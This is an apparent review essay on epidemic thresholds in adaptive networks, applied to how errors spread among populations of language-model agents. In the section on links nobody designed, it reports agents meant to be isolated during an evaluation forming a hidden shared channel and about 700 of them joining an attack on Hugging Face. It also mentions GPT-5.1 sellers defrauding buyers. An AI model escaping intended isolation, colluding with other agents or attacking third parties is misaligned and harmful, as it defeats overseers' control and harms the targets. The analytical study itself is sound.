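At an infection rate of 3, the system is bistable. A few cases die out, but an epidemic that has already infected most of the population continues. If the rate rises from 3 to 6 long enough for the infection to take over and then returns to 3, the epidemic remains. Ending it requires a rate below about 1.5. Because of this hysteresis, the current infection rate alone does not determine the number of infected nodes.

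The static model is thus wrong about whether an epidemic occurs at a rate of 1, and at a rate of 3 it is right only if an epidemic is already under way. Where the epidemic persists, the static model predicts its size almost perfectly. Gross and colleagues likewise found that faster rewiring hardly reduced the size of an established epidemic. Of the three respects in which a static model might transfer, only cascade size does so here. The model puts the critical point in the wrong place and misses one of the qualitative phenomena.

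Gross and colleagues reported that the jumps and hysteresis occur at all finite rewiring rates. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues show that this is too strong. The epidemic starts with a jump only if

w > r × (⟨k⟩ + 1)/(⟨k⟩ − 1)

which for an average degree of 20 means that w must be at least 1.1 times r. Gross and colleagues used a recovery rate of 0.002, so the boundary lay at a rewiring rate of about 0.0022, while they studied rates of up to 0.6. On that scale it is hard to distinguish from zero. In sparser networks the condition is stricter, and for an average degree of 2 the formula requires w to exceed 3r. A population that drops infected contacts more slowly than they recover would see a higher threshold but no jump.

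### Early slowdowns, fluctuations and cycles

The simulations by Gross and colleagues confirmed the steady states of their equations at an average degree of 20, but equations that predict the final state correctly can still be wrong about how the epidemic reaches it. In *Adaptive networks*, Marceau, Noël and colleagues (2010) modeled the whole course of the epidemic with equations that group nodes by how many contacts they have and how many of those are infected. They checked the predictions against 10,000 simulations with 25,000 nodes each.

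In one case, every node began with exactly two links and 10% were infected. The infection spread, then slowed as healthy nodes cut their links to infected ones. The slowdown did not mean the outbreak was nearly over, because the healthy nodes were accumulating links to each other, which increased the danger. After half the average length of an illness, nearly half the population was infected, yet about 90% of healthy nodes' links led to other healthy nodes. The infection then entered this well-connected group and caused a second burst, which peaked after about one average illness.

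Marceau and colleagues also compared three starting networks with an average degree of 2: one where every node had two links, one with random links, and one with hubs. With one set of rates, all three ended with the same infected share, though the share changed differently over time. With faster rewiring and slower infection, the epidemic survived on the random network and the one with hubs but died out where every node had two links. The formula (r + w)/⟨k⟩ puts the threshold for all three at 0.0225, well below the infection rate of 0.04, so it predicts an epidemic on each. It fails for the network where every node has two links because a node that catches the infection from one contact has only one other to pass it to.

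The starting network thus affects whether an epidemic gets going, but Marceau and colleagues found no sign that it affects the final state of an established one. By then, rewiring has replaced so many of the original links that the final state seems to depend only on the average degree and the three rates. This is a conjecture, because they could not solve their equations analytically. If it holds, a detailed map of the starting network helps predict whether an epidemic will start, but is nearly useless for predicting what happens after it is established. A list of hubs to vaccinate or monitor has the same limitation, because the hubs at the peak may not be the ones on the list.

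The original three equations matched the simulations at an average degree of 20 but were less accurate at 7 and least accurate at 2. This matters for language-model agents because those that Alisch and colleagues studied settled into a few lasting pairs.

Shaw and Schwartz (2008), in *Fluctuating epidemics on adaptive networks*, added a period of immunity after recovery and let immune nodes rewire too. They again found a range of infection rates in which an established epidemic could persist but a new one could not invade. Within this range, the number of infected nodes fluctuated more as the infection rate fell towards the point where the epidemic collapses. In the simulations, halving the distance to the collapse point raised the fluctuations, relative to the average number infected, by about 50%. The corresponding equations with added noise predicted about 20%, and the simulated figure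 depended on the number of nodes. Growing fluctuations might therefore signal that an epidemic is about to end, but not that one is about to start. Close to the collapse point, an established epidemic also tended to die out sooner by chance.

Shaw and Schwartz found another possible signal in the timing. The number of infected nodes peaked after the number of their healthy neighbors did, and faster rewiring lengthened the delay. At the rates they chose, which were not meant to match any real disease, the delay was only about a tenth of the average duration of an illness.

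The evidence for repeating cycles is less consistent. Gross and colleagues found them at high rewiring rates, in a narrow range of infection rates just above the persistence threshold. Dou reproduced them at w = 300, where case numbers swung more widely as the infection rate fell. Shaw and Schwartz's equations also predicted cycles, but their simulations showed none, even with 400,000 nodes. Marceau and colleagues saw none either, although they did not search systematically. Berner and colleagues explain that only a small set of starting states leads to a cycle in the original model, so observing one takes very large simulations.

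Small changes to the rewiring rule make cycles much more common. In *Robust oscillations in SIS epidemics on adaptive networks*, Gross and Kevrekidis let the rewiring rate rise in proportion to the share of infected nodes, as if everyone followed the same news. Large, regular swings in case numbers appeared over a wide range of infection rates. In *Bursting endemic bubbles in an adaptive network* (2017), healthy nodes rewire after a delay, and cases also oscillate on several kinds of starting network, including ones with hubs.

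The news-driven rule also removes most of the protection against new epidemics. Nobody rewires when nobody is infected, so the network initially behaves as if its links were fixed, and the invasion threshold drops back to r/⟨k⟩, which is 0.05 instead of 5.05 in the example above. Agents that cut links only after a general alarm would therefore be as easy to invade as passive nodes, however strongly they reacted later.

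### If infection is hidden, replacements are scarce or avoidance is costly

Gross and colleagues wanted the simplest possible example of an adaptive network. Berner and colleagues say that the main purpose of such early models was to draw attention to new phenomena, and they expect adaptive behaviour to be one small part of future epidemic forecasts, alongside factors such as age structure, travel and realistic contact patterns. The thresholds depend on some generous assumptions about the healthy nodes, so they are best read as illustrating a phenomenon.

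The most important is that a healthy node always knows which of its contacts are infected. Shaw and Schwartz say openly that their nodes have perfect knowledge of both current and potential contacts, and they mention sexually transmitted diseases without symptoms as a case where this would fail. The rough count above shows how much is at stake. Suppose a share h of cases are invisible, so that nobody cuts links to them. Such a case passes on the infection for a whole illness, and the reproduction number becomes

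R = p⟨k⟩ × (h/r + (1 − h)/(r + w))

In the example with w = 100, hiding 1% of cases halves the invasion threshold, from 5.05 to about 2.5, and hiding 10% lowers it to about 0.46. However fast healthy nodes rewire, the threshold cannot rise above r/(h⟨k⟩), because above that value the hidden cases alone can sustain the epidemic. Late recognition has nearly the same effect as hiding 10% of cases. If every case is hidden for the first tenth of an average illness, the threshold is about 0.48.

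The hundredfold gain from rewiring therefore depends almost entirely on quick and nearly complete detection. Such detection is doubtful among AI agents, because a false answer from a contact may look the same as a correct one. When most errors go unnoticed, the static threshold is a better guide than the adaptive one. At h = 50%, for instance, rewiring only doubles the static threshold.

Agents that cannot see who is infected may pick infected replacements for the links they cut. This matters little at the start of an epidemic, when nearly everyone is healthy, but a great deal once most nodes are infected. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that the overall behavior stayed the same when Zanette and Risau-Gusmán let healthy nodes rewire to anyone at random. According to Do and Gross, rewiring still helped to suppress the disease in versions where infected nodes also rewired and isolation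 was less effective. But if infected nodes replaced every lost contact with a healthy one, they would keep their ⟨k⟩ links, and the invasion threshold would return to r/⟨k⟩. A compromised agent that is free to contact strangers could do this.

The model also assumes that nodes can always replace the links they cut. Bistability depends on this assumption because the dense healthy group forms out of replacement links, but the invasion threshold does not, since it counts only the links that the infected node loses. The result can be worse when a replacement has to take over an infected person's exposed position. Berner and colleagues describe a model by Scarpino and colleagues in which healthy substitutes step in for infected workers in key roles. It has a similar hysteresis loop but is more favourable to the disease, and it explains why cases in some epidemics accelerate early on, which common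 models without adaptation cannot.

Finally, nodes in the model lose nothing by changing partners. In the bistable example with p = 3 and w = 100, healthy nodes cut about 33 SI links for every one that transmits the infection. In an established epidemic they keep doing this indefinitely, yet 98% of nodes are infected, the same share as with fixed links. If each change of partner meant losing a useful collaborator or checking a new one, agents would have good reason to stop. *Cost-Optimal Switching Protection Strategy in Adaptive Networks* (2015) treats switching off links to infected nodes as a protection strategy with a cost to minimise. Such a cost would lower the rewiring rate and therefore the invasion threshold.

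Beliefs differ from diseases because people who hold a false belief do not regard themselves as infected. They may cut links to those who disagree, just as others cut links to them. Do and Gross review a model by Holme and Newman in which a randomly chosen node either adopts a neighbour's opinion or moves one of its links to someone who already shares its own. When link moves made up less than about 46% of these events, most of the network ended up in one large community with a single opinion. Above that, it broke into many small communities, each with its own opinion. Do and Gross did not find the epidemic model's bistable range in such opinion models, since the rules do not make one opinion gain links at the other's expense. A false belief among agents therefore behaves like a disease if only one side avoids the other, and like an opinion if both do.

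### Hysteresis does not prove that nodes rewire

Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues show that a sudden, persistent outbreak does not imply that agents were changing their links. They reduce five epidemic models to a single equation for the number of infected nodes, in which the infection rate per case depends on how many nodes are already infected. If that rate rises with the number of cases at the threshold, the epidemic starts with a jump and is bistable, whatever made the rate rise.

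In one of their models, the links are fixed, but two infected members of a trio can infect the third more strongly together than separately. In another, two diseases circulate at once and each makes the other easier to catch. Both models produce a jump once the extra effect is strong enough. *Adaptive Epidemic Dynamics on Hypergraphs with Group-Level Immunization and Rewiring* (2026) also finds abrupt outbreaks and bistability when transmission occurs in groups of three or more, but an ordinary threshold when it occurs in pairs. Banerjee and Moghaddas's language-model agents showed hysteresis on networks that never changed.

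According to Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, overall case numbers near the threshold cannot distinguish these mechanisms. Behaviour further from the threshold can, including the width of the bistable range, and they describe a way to estimate the infection rate per case from simulated or recorded outbreaks. For AI agents, someone with the message logs can often test this more directly by checking whether agents stopped contacting partners after those partners failed, and whether the healthy agents then had more contact with each other.

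## How do AI agents form and change their links in practice?

Several teams have recorded who talks to whom in populations of language-model agents. Wherever the agents could change their links, they did, so the fixed-link assumption fails for them. They mostly let contacts lapse, gathered around already prominent partners, or dropped accounts whose posts added little. This behavior does not clearly match the avoidance rule of the adaptive epidemic model, in which healthy nodes cut their links to infected ones. None of these studies shows agents leaving a partner unprompted because it failed or misled them.

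### Most contacts lapse within hours

The most detailed record comes from Alisch and colleagues, who ran the same world of 50 agents ten times, for about 70 hours each. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats, and each kept its own notes. For every hour, Alisch and colleagues classed each pair of agents that had ever been in contact as talking (in contact for fewer than seven hours in a row), sustained (seven or more) or silent.

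From one hour to the next, a talking pair had a 0.565 probability of falling silent and a 0.042 probability of becoming a sustained pair. A silent pair resumed contact with a probability of 0.014 an hour, which implies an average wait of about 70 hours, as long as the whole run. Sustained pairs were more stable, with a 0.81 probability of continuing for another hour. If that probability stays constant, they would last only about five more hours on average.

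In this population's first hour, almost every agent was in contact with others. By hour 65, the connected core of the network consisted of a few pairs. A cascade that reaches one agent in an isolated pair can spread only to the other. A static model would therefore rate the same 50 agents as vulnerable if it used the first-hour network, and as nearly safe if it used the network at hour 65.

Some evidence suggests that this network is adaptive, with links that respond to the agents' states. Alisch and colleagues used the language model's internal activations to score the emotions and traits that agents expressed in their first two hours of contact. Pairs with pronounced, well-matched traits became sustained pairs at 1.30 times the usual rate, while some badly matched pairs did so at 0.59 times the usual rate. Similarity between the agents' fixed personalities predicted very little. So what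 an agent expresses affects which of its links survive, and its accumulated memories affect how it behaves. The effect is modest and concerns emotional tone and character. The agents had no tasks, so their links could not respond to a partner's failure at one.

The pattern also depends on the language model. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air kept more sustained partners than those running on Qwen3.5, the study's main model. In the main setup, some pairs formed in several of the ten worlds, more often than the agents' general sociability would explain. Alisch and colleagues suggest that this regularity could help predict how errors spread. But with the other models or other sets of personas, pairs did not recur more often than sociability would explain, so a forecast of who will link to whom may not carry over to a new population.

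### Agents that choose from a list favour hubs

In most experiments on link formation, agents pick partners from a list that the researchers supply. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million such choices from four language models. Each network grew from four members to 1,500. Each newcomer saw 10 or 50 randomly chosen members, along with their number of connections and one attribute, such as age or political orientation, and picked two, three or five of them. Newcomers consistently preferred members who already had many connections. They also preferred members who resembled them, and the networks split most strongly along political and religious lines.

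This pattern probably comes partly from the list, which showed newcomers only each member's connections and one attribute. When Alisch and colleagues let agents talk freely, those from the same region were no more likely to be in contact, and those with similar personalities were only slightly more likely. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), agents that saw only how many connections each member had built star-shaped networks around a few members. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, describes an early experiment in which a single hub emerged because the language model favoured certain names. When the experimenters shuffled the names at each step, the network looked much more like those of standard models, in which well-connected nodes attract more links. What a platform displays about its members may therefore shape the network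 as much as the agents' own preferences do.

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, the 100 agents had more information on which to base their links, because they formed them while answering questions together or debating. At each step, a program paired up agents. One agent in each pair wrote a message to persuade the other, and the receiver set the strength of the link by deciding how much text, how many further rounds of discussion and how much reasoning effort to allow.

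Agents running on the stronger model of a family, such as GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4.1 mini, usually became more prominent. However, the roles researchers assigned could outweigh ability. Agents assigned to explain became more prominent than agents assigned to verify, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. Predicting which agents will become hubs therefore requires knowing their instructions as well as their abilities.

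Two features of the protocol limit what this experiment can show. The pairing program offered types of agent more often if they were already prominent, which built in some of the concentration from the start. The protocol also had no step for removing a link. This second limit matters most for the test of contagion, in which the researchers froze each finished network and let the agents exchange messages for five rounds. False claims spread faster and reached more of the network when they came from central agents, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. This result agrees with static theory, but an agent that noticed a hub's false claims had no way to disconnect from it.

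The agents in these experiments also had no information about the risks of a partner. Theories of strategic linking assume that each agent weighs a partner's benefits against its risks, so they explain little about these agents' choices.

### A public platform for agents

Moltbook is a social platform where people register AI agents, which then post, comment and vote in topic groups. For *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) collected the platform's public activity for 30 days from 28 January 2026. Their dataset covers 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments.

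Activity was highly concentrated. The top 1% of agents, about 119 of them, accounted for 29% of all engagement, and one general-interest group received nearly two thirds of the comments. Betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others, was even more concentrated. The top 1% of agents held 58% of it in the network built from agents' activity on posts. Some theoretical results for networks with hubs assume that degrees follow a power law, under which very large hubs are rare but not negligible. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a power law fitted Moltbook poorly, so those results may not apply to it.

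Which agents count as hubs also depends on link direction. The most active account wrote 1,009 posts and 1,624 comments. Another wrote only three posts, which drew 3,191 comments. The second account could pass an error to many others with a single post, while the first was more exposed to other accounts' errors.

Many contacts were very short. Mukherjee and colleagues found 5,479 bursts in which at least five agents commented or voted on the same post within ten minutes. These bursts lasted about four minutes on average. A network that combined a month of activity would represent all these encounters as lasting links, so a static model run on it would let a cascade spread along many routes that were open only briefly.

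*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) covers 78 days on Moltbook, including some after Meta bought the platform on 10 March 2026. Its reply network contains 18,881 agents but only 1,774 pairs in which each agent replied to the other. Those pairs include at most 3,548 agents, so at least four fifths of the agents had no mutual partner. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) likewise found that comments on Moltbook mostly went one way, while users of Reddit, a similar platform for people, replied to each other much more often.

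Moltbook is very different from the world that Alisch and colleagues built, where 82% of links in private messages ran in both directions. Moltbook's public format probably does not fully explain the difference, because Alisch and colleagues' agents formed larger cliques and more sustained pairs when they had only the public feed. Size may also matter, since an agent among 50 will keep meeting the same few others and an agent among thousands may not.

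A small minority of agents on Moltbook also had a large share of the followers. According to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), an agent's number of posts was only weakly correlated with its number of followers (0.25), and agents tended to follow those with high karma, a score that reflects other agents' approval. The study concludes that agents seek out peers who have proved reliable. But an account that appears often in other agents' feeds may gain both karma and followers, so the link between the two does not show that followers assessed reliability.

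Humans steered these agents in several ways, but the extent is unclear from the public record. Owners choose each agent's model, prompt, memory and tools, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* notes that researchers generally cannot see these choices. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* attributes a modest daytime rise in activity to the time zones of the people who start the agents' sessions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the platform.

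The MoltGraph data contain two more signs of human influence. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded accounts they knew were linked to the platform's maintenance, the number of posts with a burst of coordinated activity in their comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375. They also list the same X (formerly Twitter) account for all ten agents whose posts attracted the most discussion. Either one person was behind the platform's largest hubs or the ownership data are faulty. In both cases, it would be a mistake to treat the network as the product of independent decisions by 11,874 agents. The data are better evidence of the conditions in which a cascade would spread on such a platform than of how agents choose their partners.

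### Links that nobody designed

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another during an evaluation formed a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The counts come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

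The network that OpenAI designed had no links, so a static cascade model would give it a reproduction number of zero, whatever the transmission rate. The real network was closer to fully connected, because agents that found the channel could reach all the others there. The rewiring models considered so far would also have missed this, since they move existing links and there were none. A map of the intended connections therefore can't be used as an upper limit on how far something can spread among agents that can look for one another.

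### Observed rules and the epidemic rule

Two experiments come closer to the adaptive epidemic model because they let agents remove links as well as add them. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, had eight agents play 16 rounds of a game on a changing network. Each agent started with $1. In every round it could cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defect and keep its money. A program then selected either a random neighbour, which the agent could keep or remove, or a random stranger, which it could add or skip. The researchers prompted the agent to base this choice on what the selected player had done in the previous round.

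When all eight agents ran on a cooperative model, Mistral or Llama 3, the average number of links tended to grow. When they ran on Gemma 3, which often defected, the average fell. We would expect both trends if agents dropped partners that had defected, but Fardnia and colleagues do not report how often agents removed a defector compared with a cooperator. They also told the agents to look at past behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have done so unprompted.

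In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate about 1,000 human users of the social networks X or Bluesky who were discussing COVID-19 vaccines, the war in Ukraine or the 2024 US election. At each of 2,000 steps, one simulated user read some posts and wrote a new one. With a fixed probability, it then unfollowed one account and followed another, so the number of links stayed the same. It usually chose the new account from five random candidates.

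The simulation used a probability to decide when a user would move a link, and the language model chose whom to drop. The probability that best reproduced the real networks was 0.03 for Bluesky, 0.2 for the vaccine discussion and 0.5 for Ukraine. At those values, about 60, 400 and 1,000 links moved over a whole run, or at most one per user on average. Because so few links moved on Bluesky, much of the simulation's agreement with the real network there may come from the starting network.

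Gu and colleagues also gave five language models the same sequence of decisions. Any two models agreed on whom to unfollow in 58% to 74% of cases, and agreed less often on whom to follow. The models often explained unfollowing an account by describing its posts as redundant or low in quality. Of these reasons, low quality is the closest to avoiding an unreliable partner. But Gu and colleagues sorted the explanations by keyword and did not test whether users who spread false claims lost followers.

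The table compares these rules with the one in the adaptive epidemic model.

| Setting | How links form | Why links end | Total number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive epidemic model | A healthy node replaces each link it cuts | The contact is infected | Constant |
| Alisch and colleagues | Any agent can contact any other | Contact lapses | Falls after the first hours |
| *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* | A program pairs agents and the receiver sets the strength | They never end | Grows |
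| Fardnia and colleagues | A program offers a random stranger | A program offers a random neighbour for removal | Rises or falls |
| Gu and colleagues | A user picks one of a few candidates | The user judges an account the least worth following | Constant |

These differences affect which results of the epidemic model carry over. The model's hysteresis depends on replacement links, which build up a dense group of healthy nodes. The agents that Alisch and colleagues studied mostly lost contacts without replacing them, so no such group would form this way. In the simulation by Gu and colleagues, links do come back, but each user judges others by how well their posts fit its own, so supporters and opponents of a claim can avoid each other. This is closer to the opinion models that Do and Gross reviewed, in which they did not find the epidemic model's bistable range.

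### Do agents leave partners that fail or mislead them?

In the game that Fardnia and colleagues ran, a cooperator loses 5 cents each time it pays a neighbour that gives nothing back, so it has a reason to drop defectors. The version with mixed models allows a rough check of whether agents do so. Two of the eight agents ran on Phi 3, which cooperated only 28% of the time on one type of starting network. On that network, the average degree settled at 6.5, which means that 26 of the 28 possible links existed. Thirteen of the possible links involve a Phi 3 agent, so at least 11 of those were in place on average. The other agents had therefore hardly isolated the two that defected most, even though the prompt told them to consider past behaviour. The models were small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might act differently.

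GPT-5.1, a newer model, did little better in a market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) had four GPT-5.1 buyers and four GPT-5.1 sellers trade for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a problem that could be large or small, but only the seller could tell which. A seller could save money by using a cheap treatment that solved only small problems. A buyer with a large problem would then pay for a treatment that didn't work, and would see this in its earnings for the round.

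In one version, buyers could recognise sellers from round to round and so avoid any that had cheated them. This had small and inconsistent effects on the sellers' honesty. Buyers chose mainly by price, and sellers kept trying to defraud them unless the researchers had given the sellers a concern for others' welfare. The buyers also concentrated on fewer sellers than human buyers had in a comparable experiment, so the failure of a popular seller would do more damage.

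This result needs careful interpretation because the players knew which round would be the last. Standard game theory also predicts that reputation will change nothing in that case if sellers are purely self-interested. In addition, Erlei and Meub based their conclusion about discipline on the sellers' behaviour. Counting how often buyers left a seller after a bad treatment would give more direct evidence.

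*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) comes closest to showing avoidance. Its agents used a system called RepuNet to form reputations and share gossip about one another. With RepuNet, cooperative agents clustered together and isolated those with low reputations. Without it, cooperation collapsed and no such clusters formed. So language-model agents can avoid bad partners when designers give them a way to track reputations, but they did not do so without one. The dense cluster of cooperators resembles the vulnerable healthy group in the adaptive epidemic.

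None of these experiments started a cascade and then recorded whether agents cut their links to the partners it had reached, so the rewiring rate w has no measured value. If agents keep talking to partners that have failed, w is zero and the invasion threshold is the static one, r/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree when the shock arrives. If agents rely on a reputation system, the threshold depends on how many failures become known. The agents in RepuNet shared mostly positive gossip, so some failures might go unreported, and in the epidemic model, hiding one case in ten can remove most of rewiring's protection.

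## Does it matter how fast links change compared with the spread?

Whether a static model applies depends on how fast links change compared with how fast an error spreads. If links last a month, the network is effectively fixed for an error that crosses the population in an hour, but not for one that takes a year. Even a good measurement of how quickly AI agents drop failed partners is therefore of little use without a measurement of how quickly errors spread.

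*SIR epidemics in dynamic contact networks* (Volz and Meyers, 2007) uses a single model to cover the range from fixed links to links that change very fast. Each person keeps the same number of contacts but swaps partners at a constant rate, whether or not anyone is ill. People who recover are immune. If swaps are rare compared with infections, the epidemic behaves as it would on a fixed network, which physicists call quenched. If swaps are very frequent, which physicists call the annealed case, each infection in effect reaches a random member of the population, with well-connected people more likely to be infected. The spread then depends on how many contacts each person has, not on who those contacts are. When the rates are similar, neither simplification works and a forecast needs the swap rate itself.

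### The threshold at each extreme

In an annealed network, an infection can spread if

β/μ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees, and β and μ are again the transmission and recovery rates. For a fixed random network where recovery brings immunity, Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give the condition

T > ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

where T is the probability that an infected node infects a given contact before it recovers, which is β/(β + μ) if both happen at constant rates. Fixed links slow the infection in two ways. The link through which a node caught the infection leads back to someone who has already had it, which is why ⟨k⟩ is subtracted. And each contact can catch the infection only once, so any further transmission along the same link is wasted.

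Suppose everyone has four contacts, so that ⟨k⟩ is 4 and ⟨k²⟩ is 16. With fast reshuffling, the infection spreads if β/μ is above 4/16, or 0.25. With fixed links, T has to be above 4/12, or one third, which requires β/μ to be above 0.5. An infection with a β/μ of 0.4 would therefore spread with fast reshuffling but die out with fixed links. The simple formula R = k × β/μ describes the fast-reshuffling, or annealed, case.

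The Volz and Meyers equations also give the threshold between the extremes, which is (μ + ρ)/(2μ + 4ρ) for four contacts and a swap rate ρ.

| Average length of a contact | Threshold for β/μ |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.50 |
| Ten times as long as an illness | 0.46 |
| As long as an illness | 0.33 |
| A tenth as long as an illness | 0.26 |
| Almost zero | 0.25 |

In this example, a static model is accurate to within about 10% if contacts last ten times as long as an illness. If they last a tenth as long, knowing how many contacts each person has is enough. The swap rate therefore matters over a roughly hundredfold range.

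Volz and Meyers applied their model to a 1996 syphilis outbreak among teenagers in Atlanta. They estimated that a sexual contact lasted about a month and an infection about five months, which puts the outbreak inside that range. The model predicted that 97% of the population would eventually be infected, but the estimated prevalence was 35%. Volz and Meyers call the 97% a worst case because doctors were treating people during the outbreak. They also note that small changes in the transmission or recovery rate greatly alter the predicted size. Choosing the right regime therefore helps little if these rates are uncertain.

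If nodes can be reinfected, the gap between the thresholds for fixed links and fast mixing is smaller when degrees are equal. Taylor, Taylor and Kiss (2011), in *Epidemic threshold and control in a dynamic network*, studied a network whose links appear and disappear at random. When everyone starts with four links and the recovery rate is 1, the threshold is about 0.36 with fixed links and 0.25 under fast mixing. They also warn against relying on a reproduction number calculated at the start, because it doesn't describe the network the infection will meet later. In their examples, the initial R is about 1.29 on a network that thins from six links per node to three, and about 0.77 on one that grows from six to nine.

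Hubs can make it easier for an infection to persist on a fixed network than on one whose links change fast. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, showed that on a fixed network a hub with k contacts can keep an infection going once β/μ is above 1/√k, because the contacts it infects reinfect it after it recovers. For a hub with 100 contacts, that threshold is 0.1. The effect disappears if links reshuffle fast, because the hub has different contacts by the time it recovers, or if recovery brings immunity. In their simulations with immunity, the threshold stayed close to the mean-field value of 0.31, although the hub formula predicted between 0.06 and 0.11. So if an operator resets a corrupted hub agent but leaves its contacts alone, the error may come back, and a model that uses only the number of contacts each agent has would understate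 the danger.

All these limits assume that links change for reasons unrelated to the infection. If healthy nodes cut links because a contact is infected, faster change raises the threshold, as in the adaptive epidemic model, instead of leading to the annealed threshold.

### Fixed and reshuffled partners in language-model populations

The best test of these limits with language models comes from Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They reused a game from Flint and colleagues in which agents with short memories try to pick the same word as each partner they meet. They drew choices from the earlier study's probability tables for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 instead of querying a model at each meeting, which let them simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents with eleven pairs of words.

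Passaro and colleagues compared four networks. In one, every agent could meet every other, and in another, every agent had exactly four partners. The other two had a minimum of four partners per agent. One had prominent hubs and an average degree of 8.6 among 10,000 agents, and the other had nearly equal degrees and an average of 4.8. As a control, they reshuffled all the links before every meeting, keeping each agent's degree the same.

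For two pairs of words, large populations of Llama agents never agreed when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four fixed partners, they reached consensus on the pair "young" and "old" in every run, at every population size. The same happened on the network with nearly equal degrees. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links, no run on either network reached consensus. Reshuffling left the degrees unchanged, so the difference must come from meeting the same partners repeatedly.

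Lasting partners probably help agents reach consensus because small groups can agree where large ones can't. When any two agents could meet, 100 Llama agents took an average of 187 rounds to agree on "young" or "old", and 200 agents took 2,160. With four fixed partners each, they took 38 and 51 rounds. An agent that keeps meeting the same four others fills its memory with their choices and can settle on a word with them, and this local agreement can then spread, whereas an agent that always meets strangers fills its memory with a mixture of both words. Passaro and colleagues show that lasting partners are necessary for the consensus, but they did not test this mechanism directly.

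The effect appeared for only one of the two word pairs on which Llama agents had failed to agree, and almost never on the network with hubs. On the other pair, "more" and "less", four fixed partners led to consensus in only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with more agents. Fixed partners can also slow consensus. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run reached consensus on both the fixed and the reshuffled networks, and reshuffling made it faster in 31 of them and slower in 3. With reshuffling, the ten slowest combinations took 45% less time. Passaro and colleagues suggest that groups of fixed neighbours keep local agreements that conflict with the rest of the population.

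Fixed links occasionally changed which word won, though in 40 of the 42 combinations the same word won most runs on every network. With 100,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" beat "he" in every run when all agents could meet, but "he" won every run when each agent had four fixed partners. This is also an effect of lasting partners, because if every agent has the same number of links and the links are reshuffled constantly, the equations are the same as when everyone can meet everyone, whatever that number is.

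Passaro and colleagues then measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an established word. They placed agents that always say the other word among 10,000 agents on fixed networks, and recorded the smallest share that tipped the population in at least half of 200 runs. On the network with hubs, the median share was about 3% when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least connected positions. The share for the best-connected positions varied widely. Its mean was 9%, and in some conditions the Llama agents abandoned the established word with no stubborn agents at all.

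Agents' degrees explain most of the difference between placements. Each meeting in these runs used a randomly chosen link, so an agent's share of meetings was proportional to its degree. The best-connected 2.5% of agents, with an average of 55 links each, took up about 16% of the places in meetings, as did the least connected 35%, with four or five links each. The stubborn agents thus needed roughly the same share of meetings wherever they were. Since that share depends only on degrees, the advantage of targeting hubs would probably survive fast reshuffling, although Passaro and colleagues did not use their reshuffled control in this experiment.

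The speed of link change still affects how large a stubborn minority must be to overturn the word that agents prefer. Among Phi-4 agents, randomly placed stubborn agents needed a median share of 13% when everyone had four fixed partners and 29% when everyone could meet everyone. Among Llama agents, the medians were 31% with fixed partners and 24% with full mixing. An estimate from a fully mixed population can therefore be too high or too low for a population with fixed partners, although Passaro and colleagues found that it overstated robustness for most models.

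These experiments cover only the two extremes, with links that never change or that change before every meeting. The agents did not choose their links in either case, so the results do not show what happens when agents choose whom to leave.

### What machine speed changes

The thresholds above depend on ratios of rates, such as β/μ and ρ/μ, rather than absolute speeds. If transmission, recovery and link changes all become 100 times faster, every ratio stays the same, and an outbreak that would have infected 60% of a population in 100 days infects 60% in one day. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues use this fact to simplify their equations, setting the recovery rate to 1 and measuring time in units of the average length of an illness. AI agents can act in seconds where people take hours or days, but that speed alone doesn't make models developed for human populations inapplicable.

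The outcome changes if some rates increase and others don't. Suppose partners change quickly, every agent has four contacts, an error passes along a link at a rate of 0.02 a day, and an operator repairs a corrupted agent after five days on average. Then β/μ is 0.1, R is 0.4, and the error dies out. If transmission becomes 100 times faster while repair still takes five days, β/μ is 10 and R is 40.

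With fixed links the rise is much smaller, because T is a probability and can't exceed 1. An agent with four permanent partners can pass an error on to at most three others, so R can't exceed 3, however fast the agent is. In this example, T goes from 0.09 to 0.91 and R from 0.27 to 2.7, a tenfold increase. The limit on R still offers little protection, because if repaired agents are immune, a large outbreak on this network at an R of 2.7 reaches more than 99.9% of the agents.

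Faster transmission can make a static model more accurate. If errors spread 100 times faster but agents change partners at the same pace, the links hardly change while an error is spreading. Gai and Kapadia defended their fixed network of banks on similar grounds. A static model becomes less accurate if partner changes speed up more than the spread of errors does.

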